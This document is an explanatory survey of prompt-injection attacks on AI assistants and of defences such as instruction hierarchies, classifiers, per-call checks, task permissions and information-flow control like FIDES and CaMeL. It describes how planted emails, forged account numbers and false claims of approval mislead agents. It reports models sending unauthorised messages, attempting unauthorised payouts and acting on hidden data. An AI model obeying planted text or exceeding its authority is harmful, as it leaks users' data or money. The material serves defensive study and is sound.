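Jailbreak tests are further evidence that persistence helps attackers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models in which the attacker typed to the model directly, so the results do not apply to planted text. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded with 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of longer conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Single messages worked better than conversations against three of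 Amazon's models, so ranking the models by one kind of attack did not predict their ranking under the other.

A low success rate can also produce many victims if the attack is easy to send to many assistants. At a rate of 0.2%, a message that reached 10,000 assistants would mislead about 20 of them on average. But if they all ran the same model on the same kind of task, the message might mislead almost none of them or almost all.

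### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers try to lower these rates by training models to give some sources more authority than others. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, while text from a web page or email should be treated only as information. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. In its tests, a direct attack is one where the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and an indirect attack is one that tries to redirect the model through outside material.

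Models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the model has to use information from an email, such as meeting details, while ignoring any instructions in it.

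OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to write enough attacks for training. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist the attacks while still completing the user's task. It continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, whose failure rate on OpenAI's indirect test fell to 0.21%. GPT-Red also generates the attacks for that test, so the low rate may partly reflect Astra's training on similar attacks. The Gray Swan test is better evidence that the training helps against other attackers, and the improvement on it was smaller, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

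Training a model on more attacks does not always defend it better. The study that Help Net Security describes, by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, compared two automated attack tools by retraining the same small model on each one's successful attacks. PISmith had found 7,132 and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. At worst, the model trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 tasks and the model trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11. The numbers are small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

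The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool found a trick that worked, it kept rewording it, so the model practised against thousands of versions of a few attacks. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. Better resistance need not make an agent less useful, since one of the retrained models completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before.

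But training can teach a model to recognise what an attack looks like without teaching it what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. In one test, the user asked only for a summary, but some emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The ordinary model sent a reply in 54.0% of these cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. In a separate test with more obvious attacks, neither model sent anything, but the ordinary model warned the user about 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign about only 54.6%. Both are older open models, so newer systems may not have the same weakness.

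Ranking instructions also does not help if the attacker gives no instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that false data can mislead an agent into an action its user did not intend. The paper reports such flaws in several products, including Claude in Chrome, where an attacker could make the agent click whatever he chose, and the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, where he could run code. Similarly, if an attacker forges the account number for an invoice, the assistant can follow Ruth's instruction faithfully and still pay him. To avoid this, it would have to track which facts, as well as which commands, came from a trusted source.

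### Classifiers that screen content and actions

A separate classifier can check text before the main model acts on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields screens for injected instructions, and spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's words. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 use probes to detect signs of injection in what Claude reads, and then a classifier to review risky actions before Claude takes them. The classifier can stop an attack that the probes missed, for example if an assistant that is supposed to summarise mail tries to send a file.

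Classifiers have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. If one blocks a genuine supplier's email because it contains the words "please forward this", Ruth may miss an order. Deleting the whole message is especially harmful, as the Prompt Guard result shows, because the information she needs is often in the same text as the attack.

Attackers can also avoid the wording that a classifier expects, which is how the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness with 8,400 emails in pairs. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act or made an ordinary request. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and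 0.59.

That test was difficult for Prompt Guard because it is designed to find injected commands, and the emails contained none. No classifier that sees only the email could have done the job well, since whether a claim of authority is false depends on what Ruth has authorised. A classifier that reviews actions has a better chance if it can also see her request.

### Can models be made reliable?

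Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that training and classifiers can deal with simple attacks but will fall short as agents take on more work. They argue that the usual defences treat injection as instructions hidden in data, but a capable assistant often has to act on what it reads. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, so whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that ignored all such statements would hold up genuine refunds.

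Their analysis uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which people may share it. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, Ruth's assistant may be right to send a contract to her company's lawyer but wrong to send it to a stranger who claims to be the lawyer.

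The paper's impossibility argument is based on two situations that look identical to the assistant. In one, Ruth's manager has approved the transfer of a file. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval, and nothing the assistant can check contradicts him. Since the evidence is the same, the assistant must transfer the file with the same probability, *q*, in both situations. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *q*. These add up to 1, so making one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. Better training can change *q*, but it cannot remove the trade-off.

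The proof does not show that an assistant will always face such a pair of situations. The assistant might verify a digital signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask Ruth. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and they do not call defences futile. They expect claims that an agent cannot verify to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The "always" in their title therefore depends on a prediction about how people will use agents as well as on the mathematics, so the qualifier "may" is warranted.

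Their other experiments suggest that poor judgement is a problem even without an attacker. In 100 test cases, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a task it had authority to do and to send an outsider a message it had no authority to send. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But people often give instructions casually and do not think of such a limit until the assistant has crossed it.

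In developers' measurements, Opus 5 and Astra resist far more attacks than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests that a solution for browsers may be close, because Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But the developers claim less than the article does. For example, it notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI calls Astra its most resistant model so far but does not claim that it is immune.

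OpenAI's tests of ordinary office work bear more directly on the argument about judgement. The model gets ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, with at least one safe way to finish each task. When given a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 8.0% of tests and Astra in 3.0%. This suggests that training can improve a model's judgement about what it is allowed to do, as well as its resistance to obvious attacks. The improvement was uneven, since Astra still improperly disclosed data in 4.5% of the tests for that problem.

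The two positions are closer than they appear, because a model can become much more reliable against known attacks and still be unable to tell a true claim from a well-made false one. Neither side has measured how many messages in a normal inbox contain important claims that the assistant cannot check. The assistant can ask Ruth about each one if there are few, but if there are many she will tire of the questions, as users of coding agents did. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) prefers not to rely on the model at all and judges a system by what a fully hijacked agent could still do. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access controls for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this approach, but Anthropic also treats the model alone as insufficient and combines model training with outside safeguards.

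### Evidence of criminal use

A benchmark rate measures how often attacks succeed in a test, not how likely a criminal is to rob a particular user. TechRepublic notes this about OpenAI's figures, which measure attempts in test environments. Headlines can blur the difference. In its account of Opus 4.8, VentureBeat wrote that attackers "hijacked" a browser agent 31.5% of the time, but the figure comes from Anthropic's own tests with the safeguards off. Estimating the danger to real users would also require knowing how often criminals plant instructions, how often assistants read them, and what those assistants can reach.

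In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security news site eSecurity Planet, that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. This shows what they intend, but not that anyone has used the tools or that they work. Similarly, hidden instructions on a public web page prove that someone attempted an attack or ran an experiment, but assistants may never open the page, or may open it and ignore the instructions. Confirming a success requires a record of an assistant following the instructions, and confirming a loss also requires evidence that data or money then went to the attacker.

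The best-documented cases of injection, including EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub attack, are researchers' demonstrations. The postmark-mcp server and the EvilTokens campaign were real attacks, but neither depended on misleading a model, so they provide no evidence of how often planted text succeeds.

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling computer code, which models wrongly treat as genuine instructions. The article does not say whether he meant criminals or participants in Gray Swan's competitions. The technique could be effective in either case, but his warning is evidence of its use in crime only if he meant criminals.

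Successful attacks may also go unrecognised, because the servers' logs look much the same as if the user had given the order herself. A count of publicly confirmed cases therefore probably misses some successful attacks.

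## What can be enforced outside the model?

Training and classifiers make planted text less likely to mislead a model, but some attacks still succeed. Ordinary software can limit the damage, because the model only proposes tool calls and another program runs or blocks them. The designs in this section assume that the model has already been deceived.

In the inbox example, a stranger's email led Ruth's assistant to open a price list, send it to an outside address and leave the email out of its summary. Four kinds of control could interrupt that sequence:

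- A per-call check compares the details of each call, such as the recipient, with rules set by the operator.
- A task permission covers only the actions that Ruth's current request needs.
- Data tracking records where information came from and blocks forbidden uses of it.
- Outward limits restrict where data can go, whatever the task.

All four let the assistant read the email, since Ruth asked for a summary of her mail. They differ in what happens next.

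| Control | Opening the price list | Emailing it to the stranger | Leaving the email out of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call check | Allowed if the assistant may read company files | Blocked if the address is not on an approved list | Not stopped |
| Task permission | Blocked if the permission covers only summarising | Blocked | Not stopped |
| Data tracking with a fixed plan | Not in the plan, so it never happens | Not in the plan, so it never happens | Not stopped |
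| Outward limits | Allowed | Blocked, because the stranger may not read the price list | Not stopped |

### Checking each call

Many toolkits for building agents control which tools a model can use but not how it uses them. If an agent has a refund tool and the model supplies a properly formed amount and account number, the refund goes through. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls control over which tools are available "capability gating" and control over each use "per-call authorisation". He examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, and found that none of them checked the values in a call against a policy by default before running it. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Developers can add such a check themselves if they know it is missing.

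Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and its tools. Its rules amount to the following:

```
for each call the model proposes:
    refuse if the policy does not list the tool
    refuse if a restricted value, such as the recipient,
        is not on its approved list
    refuse if a payment is not a number between 0 and the limit
    refuse if the call needs a unique reference and has none
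    otherwise allow
if anything goes wrong during the check, refuse
```

The unique reference prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The operator has to set the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. If the model could add addresses to the approved list, an attacker could plant an instruction to add their own.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic twice sent a scripted call through LangChain to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The change went through on a simulated payment system without ScopeGate, but not with it. He then tried 48 prepared ways around the check, including lookalike characters and invalid amounts, and none worked. However, these tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount, so the perfect score partly reflects fixes he made in response to the same tests.

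He also had an AI model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate payment test, three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

There is less evidence on how often these checks refuse legitimate calls and how much delay they add. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a check that wrongly refuses a quarter of such calls would still have about a 6% chance of the same result. Mellafe Zuvic reports no delay. A similar check by Dantuluri and Sundi took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Mellafe Zuvic built and tested ScopeGate himself, and he presents it as a reference design for others to use, not as part of a product.

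Checking a call against a fixed list of approved values does not show whether the call belongs to the current task. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may use a calendar, email and internal messages. The user asks only for free meeting times. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context, finds a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. Each call is within the assistant's standing permissions, but together they go well beyond the request, which the paper calls "authorisation drift".

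The RAC system starts from a record of what the user has authorised for the session, such as reading one calendar to find free times. It allows a new tool call only if that record or an earlier accepted step supports it, so it would stop the email search. The model's own explanation for the search does not count as support.

The researchers tested RAC on 1,248 sequences of calls, 1,008 of which it should have blocked. It missed none, while the best simpler check missed 509. On plans written by a language model, it caught 92.8% of the violations, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. In a test with a real MCP file server, at least 99% of checks took less than a millisecond. These are again the designers' own tests. RAC also assumes that another system has turned the user's request into an accurate authorisation. For Ruth's request, someone or something would have to record that summarising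 mail does not include opening files.

### Permission for one task

Two proposals from 2026 would create such a limited authorisation for each task. Under the first, the services that hold Ruth's accounts work out what her request allows. Under the second, a developer writes rules in advance, and a program issues a short-lived permission for each call that satisfies them.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, start from the fact that an OAuth scope can permit transfers but cannot specify "$100 to Bob". Finer scopes would not solve this, because the right amount may depend on information that nobody has yet looked up. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Their system, PAuth, handles it as follows:

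1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent cannot alter it, and the services involved receive a copy.
2. Each service uses a language model to translate the request into the call it should expect. The researchers call this a "natural-language slice", because it contains only the part of the task that concerns that call.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and how Citi produced it.
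4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

Chase's rule is short:

```
balance = the signed value from Citi
require balance > 1000
allow transfer(to = Citi, amount = balance / 4)
otherwise ask the user
```

If planted text leads the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user to confirm that specific payment. In the inbox example, no call to the document store would be expected, so the store would ask Ruth before opening the price list. She could still approve it by mistake, but a question about a price list during a mail summary should look odd.

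The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by referring them to the user. It ran all 100 legitimate tasks without asking the user anything, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 ran without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something like a file, so the services could not determine in advance what to expect. The 71% figure better reflects how people normally write requests.

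Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and every service has to pay this separately. Each service also reads the request, which reduces the user's privacy. If Ruth asks her assistant to pay a medical bill and email her sister about the diagnosis, her bank may learn about the diagnosis. The researchers have built PAuth as an add-on for MCP servers but report no product that uses it.

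AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) present in *AGENTCAP*, requires no change to the services. It sits between the agent and its MCP servers, and issues a signed token for a call only if the call meets the developer's policy. In plain words, the paper's sample rule for sending money reads:

```
to send money:
    the stated purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment
    the agent must already have permission to check the balance
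    the recipient must not come only from untrusted text
    the permission lasts 30 seconds and covers one call
```

The stated purpose offers little protection because it comes from the deceived model. Checking the recipient offers more protection. AgentCap blocks a payment if the account number appears only in a document that the agent has read, but the payment can go ahead if the user also gave that number in her request.

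Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The table compares each model with and without it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
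| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each of its checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The researchers ran each test once and wrote the policies themselves after reading descriptions of the benchmark tools and, for AgentDojo, the tasks. They did not change the AgentDojo policies once testing began. A company that writes a policy for its staff does not know in advance everything they will ask for, so it may have to block more legitimate work or leave more gaps. The paper reports no use of AgentCap in a product.

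Having the model write the rules for each request would save developers this work, but the rules can be too narrow. In the same paper's tests with GPT-4o, Progent, a system of this kind, completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had expected, so it refused legitimate calls that used other values.

### Tracking where data came from

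AgentCap's check on the recipient is a limited form of information-flow control, an older security method that labels data and tracks the labels as programs copy and combine it. Microsoft's FIDES system applies the method to everything an agent reads (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

One label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Another records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

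T ⊔ U = U

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Here, ⊔ means "combined with" and ∩ means the people in both groups. For example, if Ruth and the sales team may read the price list, and Ruth and the stranger may read his email, then only Ruth may read a text based on both.

FIDES then applies two basic rules, separately or together, depending on the tool:

```
before an action with consequences:
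    allow only if trusted data alone led to the action
before sending data:
    allow only if every recipient may read it
```

These rules do not depend on how persuasive an email is, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But the rules can make an assistant nearly useless. Once the model has read a stranger's email, everything it proposes counts as untrusted. If Ruth asked it to summarise her mail and send the summary to her manager, the first rule would block the message.

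CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by separating the plan from the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One model, which sees Ruth's request but not her mail, writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the mail but has no tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan and passes data between the steps. Ruth's request might produce this plan:

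```
mail = read_mail(today)
summary = reading_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
send_message(to = manager, text = summary)
```

The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model, which can return text but cannot call a tool. That model may return a bad summary, but it cannot add a step that opens the price list. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the instruction cannot lead it to add that step either.

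Separation alone does not protect the values the plan uses. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan finds Bob's email address in a group chat and sends him a message. An attacker who posts a false address in the chat can redirect the message without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. In this example, the policy could block any recipient address that came from the chat.

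FIDES separates the two more flexibly. Its planning model works step by step and sees trusted results directly. In place of untrusted text, it sees only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool or a second model without reading the contents. It may open the variable if it has to, but from then on its proposals count as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules off, and never with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes with the rules on. The researchers inspected such discrepancies and found that the rules had blocked the action, that the policy permitted it, or that the attack had changed only some text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though some attacks may still have had an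 effect.

The cost was high, as the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But the simple average of completion rates across the four kinds of work falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better. Other tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. In banking, for instance, many tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

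Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues later argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that this comparison is unfair. They acknowledge that CaMeL and FIDES can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but note that the tests counted a blocked action as a failure, whereas a real assistant could ask the user to approve it, as unprotected agents already do before many actions. On AgentDojo, even simple labelling cut the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the rules, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without approval than FIDES did.

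Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a colleague emails Ruth a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves her nine prompts, but if she overlooks a planted eleventh job, the assistant will treat that job as trusted too.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks some rules before the plan starts. For example, a security team might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan first and can have the planning model repair the plan. Checking every path requires it to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

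Information-flow control has come closer to ordinary use than the other methods discussed here. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI and MCP that are meant to prevent several attacks, including the one through a public GitHub issue. So far, Microsoft has run all the published tests of FIDES and Prudentia.

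### Limiting the ways out

An operator who can't label all of an agent's data can still restrict where the agent sends it. The second FIDES rule does this by checking that every recipient is allowed to read the data. Costa and colleagues point out that the rule does not prevent prompt injection. A deceived agent can still choose a bad action, but it cannot send private data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

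The travel results suggest that this protection can work without reducing the number of tasks an assistant completes. Many of the travel tools had to satisfy only the rule on recipients, and the ordinary agent completed 73.0% of tasks with the rules on and 70.0% with them off. The researchers found no real injection in this group when the rules were on, although AgentDojo's scoring recorded 11. The rules didn't reduce completion because none of these tasks required sending private data to someone who wasn't allowed to read it. The recipient rule would affect an assistant that handles contracts far more often.

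AgentCap can instead forbid an agent to hold two permissions in the same session, such as reading sensitive records and sending messages outside the company:

```
if the agent can read customer records in this session,
    do not let it send messages outside the company
```

This rule breaks up Willison's "lethal trifecta" without anyone having to judge a message's content. AgentCap tested two forbidden combinations, and the rule blocked both. It would also stop Ruth's assistant from looking up a customer's order and emailing him about it, unless she split the work between two sessions.

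Isolation limits what a deceived agent can reach. For example, one agent could read Ruth's mail without access to her files, and another could handle her files without seeing mail from strangers. Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that gives each helper agent a token that covers only its part of the work. The helper can pass on narrower permissions but not wider ones. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked helper could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the main agent's full access. The 8,100 figure reflects the size of the simulation, so the useful result is that the helper's reach stayed within its task.

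Their program also ties each token to the agent that received it, so a thief cannot use a stolen token without also impersonating that agent. VotalAI, the company where Dantuluri and Sundi work, says its commercial product follows the same principles, but the measurements come from a separate demonstration program of about 160 lines.

Splitting work between agents does not help if one agent can pass a stranger's instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that one planning model gives the next. Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned actions are carried out. For example, if a plan sends one message when an invoice is overdue and another when it is not, a false invoice can trigger the wrong message.

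Choices of this kind can also leak information, as the order of opened links did in ZombieAgent. FIDES restricts the data a call contains but does not fully account for what an observer can learn from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost every outward action once the agent had read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this gap as a deliberate relaxation of the confidentiality guarantee.

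### When the rules allow the attack

If a criminal takes over a colleague's mailbox through device code phishing, that address is still on the company's approved list, and the colleague may be entitled to read the file. An approved service can also pass data on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. These designs also depend on the tools working as described. ScopeGate could confirm that Ruth's email was going to the right customer, but it could not stop a server like postmark-mcp from adding a hidden recipient afterwards.

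A summary can be false without breaking any access rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver as planned. A stricter rule could block sending any text based on untrusted mail, but then the assistant could never send Ruth's manager a summary of a stranger's message. ScopeGate does not control what the model tells the user, and some of the successful attacks on AgentCap aimed only to change the model's answer. If the summary includes an instruction for Ruth to reconnect her calendar through an attacker's link, none of these tools will have done anything forbidden.

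Policies can also be wrong. The other successful attacks on AgentCap used values that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. Other mistakes block legitimate work. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions, and in a sample customer service policy it found two conflicting rules that prevented anyone from ever deleting a customer. The program cannot detect whether the policy's author trusted the wrong source.

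Open-ended tasks are difficult because nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. If Ruth asks her assistant to deal with whatever is in her inbox, what it has to do depends on the messages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of separating the plan from the data, because the planning model cannot write steps that appear only in text it must not see. By Costa and colleagues' count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks required actions that depended on what the agent found.

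FIDES offers a partial solution. The planning model can send the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ruth's mail contains a meeting request. A stranger can influence the answer and perhaps put a false meeting in her calendar, but a one-word answer cannot carry a new instruction. The same method can select an action from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their main tests, so their results do not show how well the method works.

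Rules can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because they were untrusted. The model saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The agent broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

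### When the user has been deceived

Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier persuades Ruth that the supplier's bank details have changed, and she tells her assistant to pay the next invoice to the new account. PAuth would find that the payment matches her signed request exactly. AgentCap would find the account number in her own instructions, which it treats as trusted. FIDES would label her message as trusted, and CaMeL would write the payment into its plan.

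Each of these systems followed its own rules. They check whether an action follows from the user's command, and this one does. If the supplier really had changed banks, Ruth would have typed the same words into the same signed-in session, so the software has no basis for treating the two cases differently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that PAuth relies on the user to review every task carefully before submitting it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists verifying intent among five problems that no current technology or regulation solves.

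The same limit applies if an attacker gets his text into the channel reserved for the user, as in AgentForger. A system that labels everything in that channel as trusted would protect the attacker's plan from outside interference as if it were the user's. In consent phishing, the attacker uses his own application, so his calls never pass through the program that checks the assistant's calls.

Software can still help a deceived user if it applies rules that her command cannot override. ScopeGate would refuse the payment if the new account was not on the company's list of verified payees, even if Ruth sincerely asked for it. It would also refuse a genuine supplier's new account until someone verified it. That person needs to check the account outside the conversation that may have misled Ruth, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.
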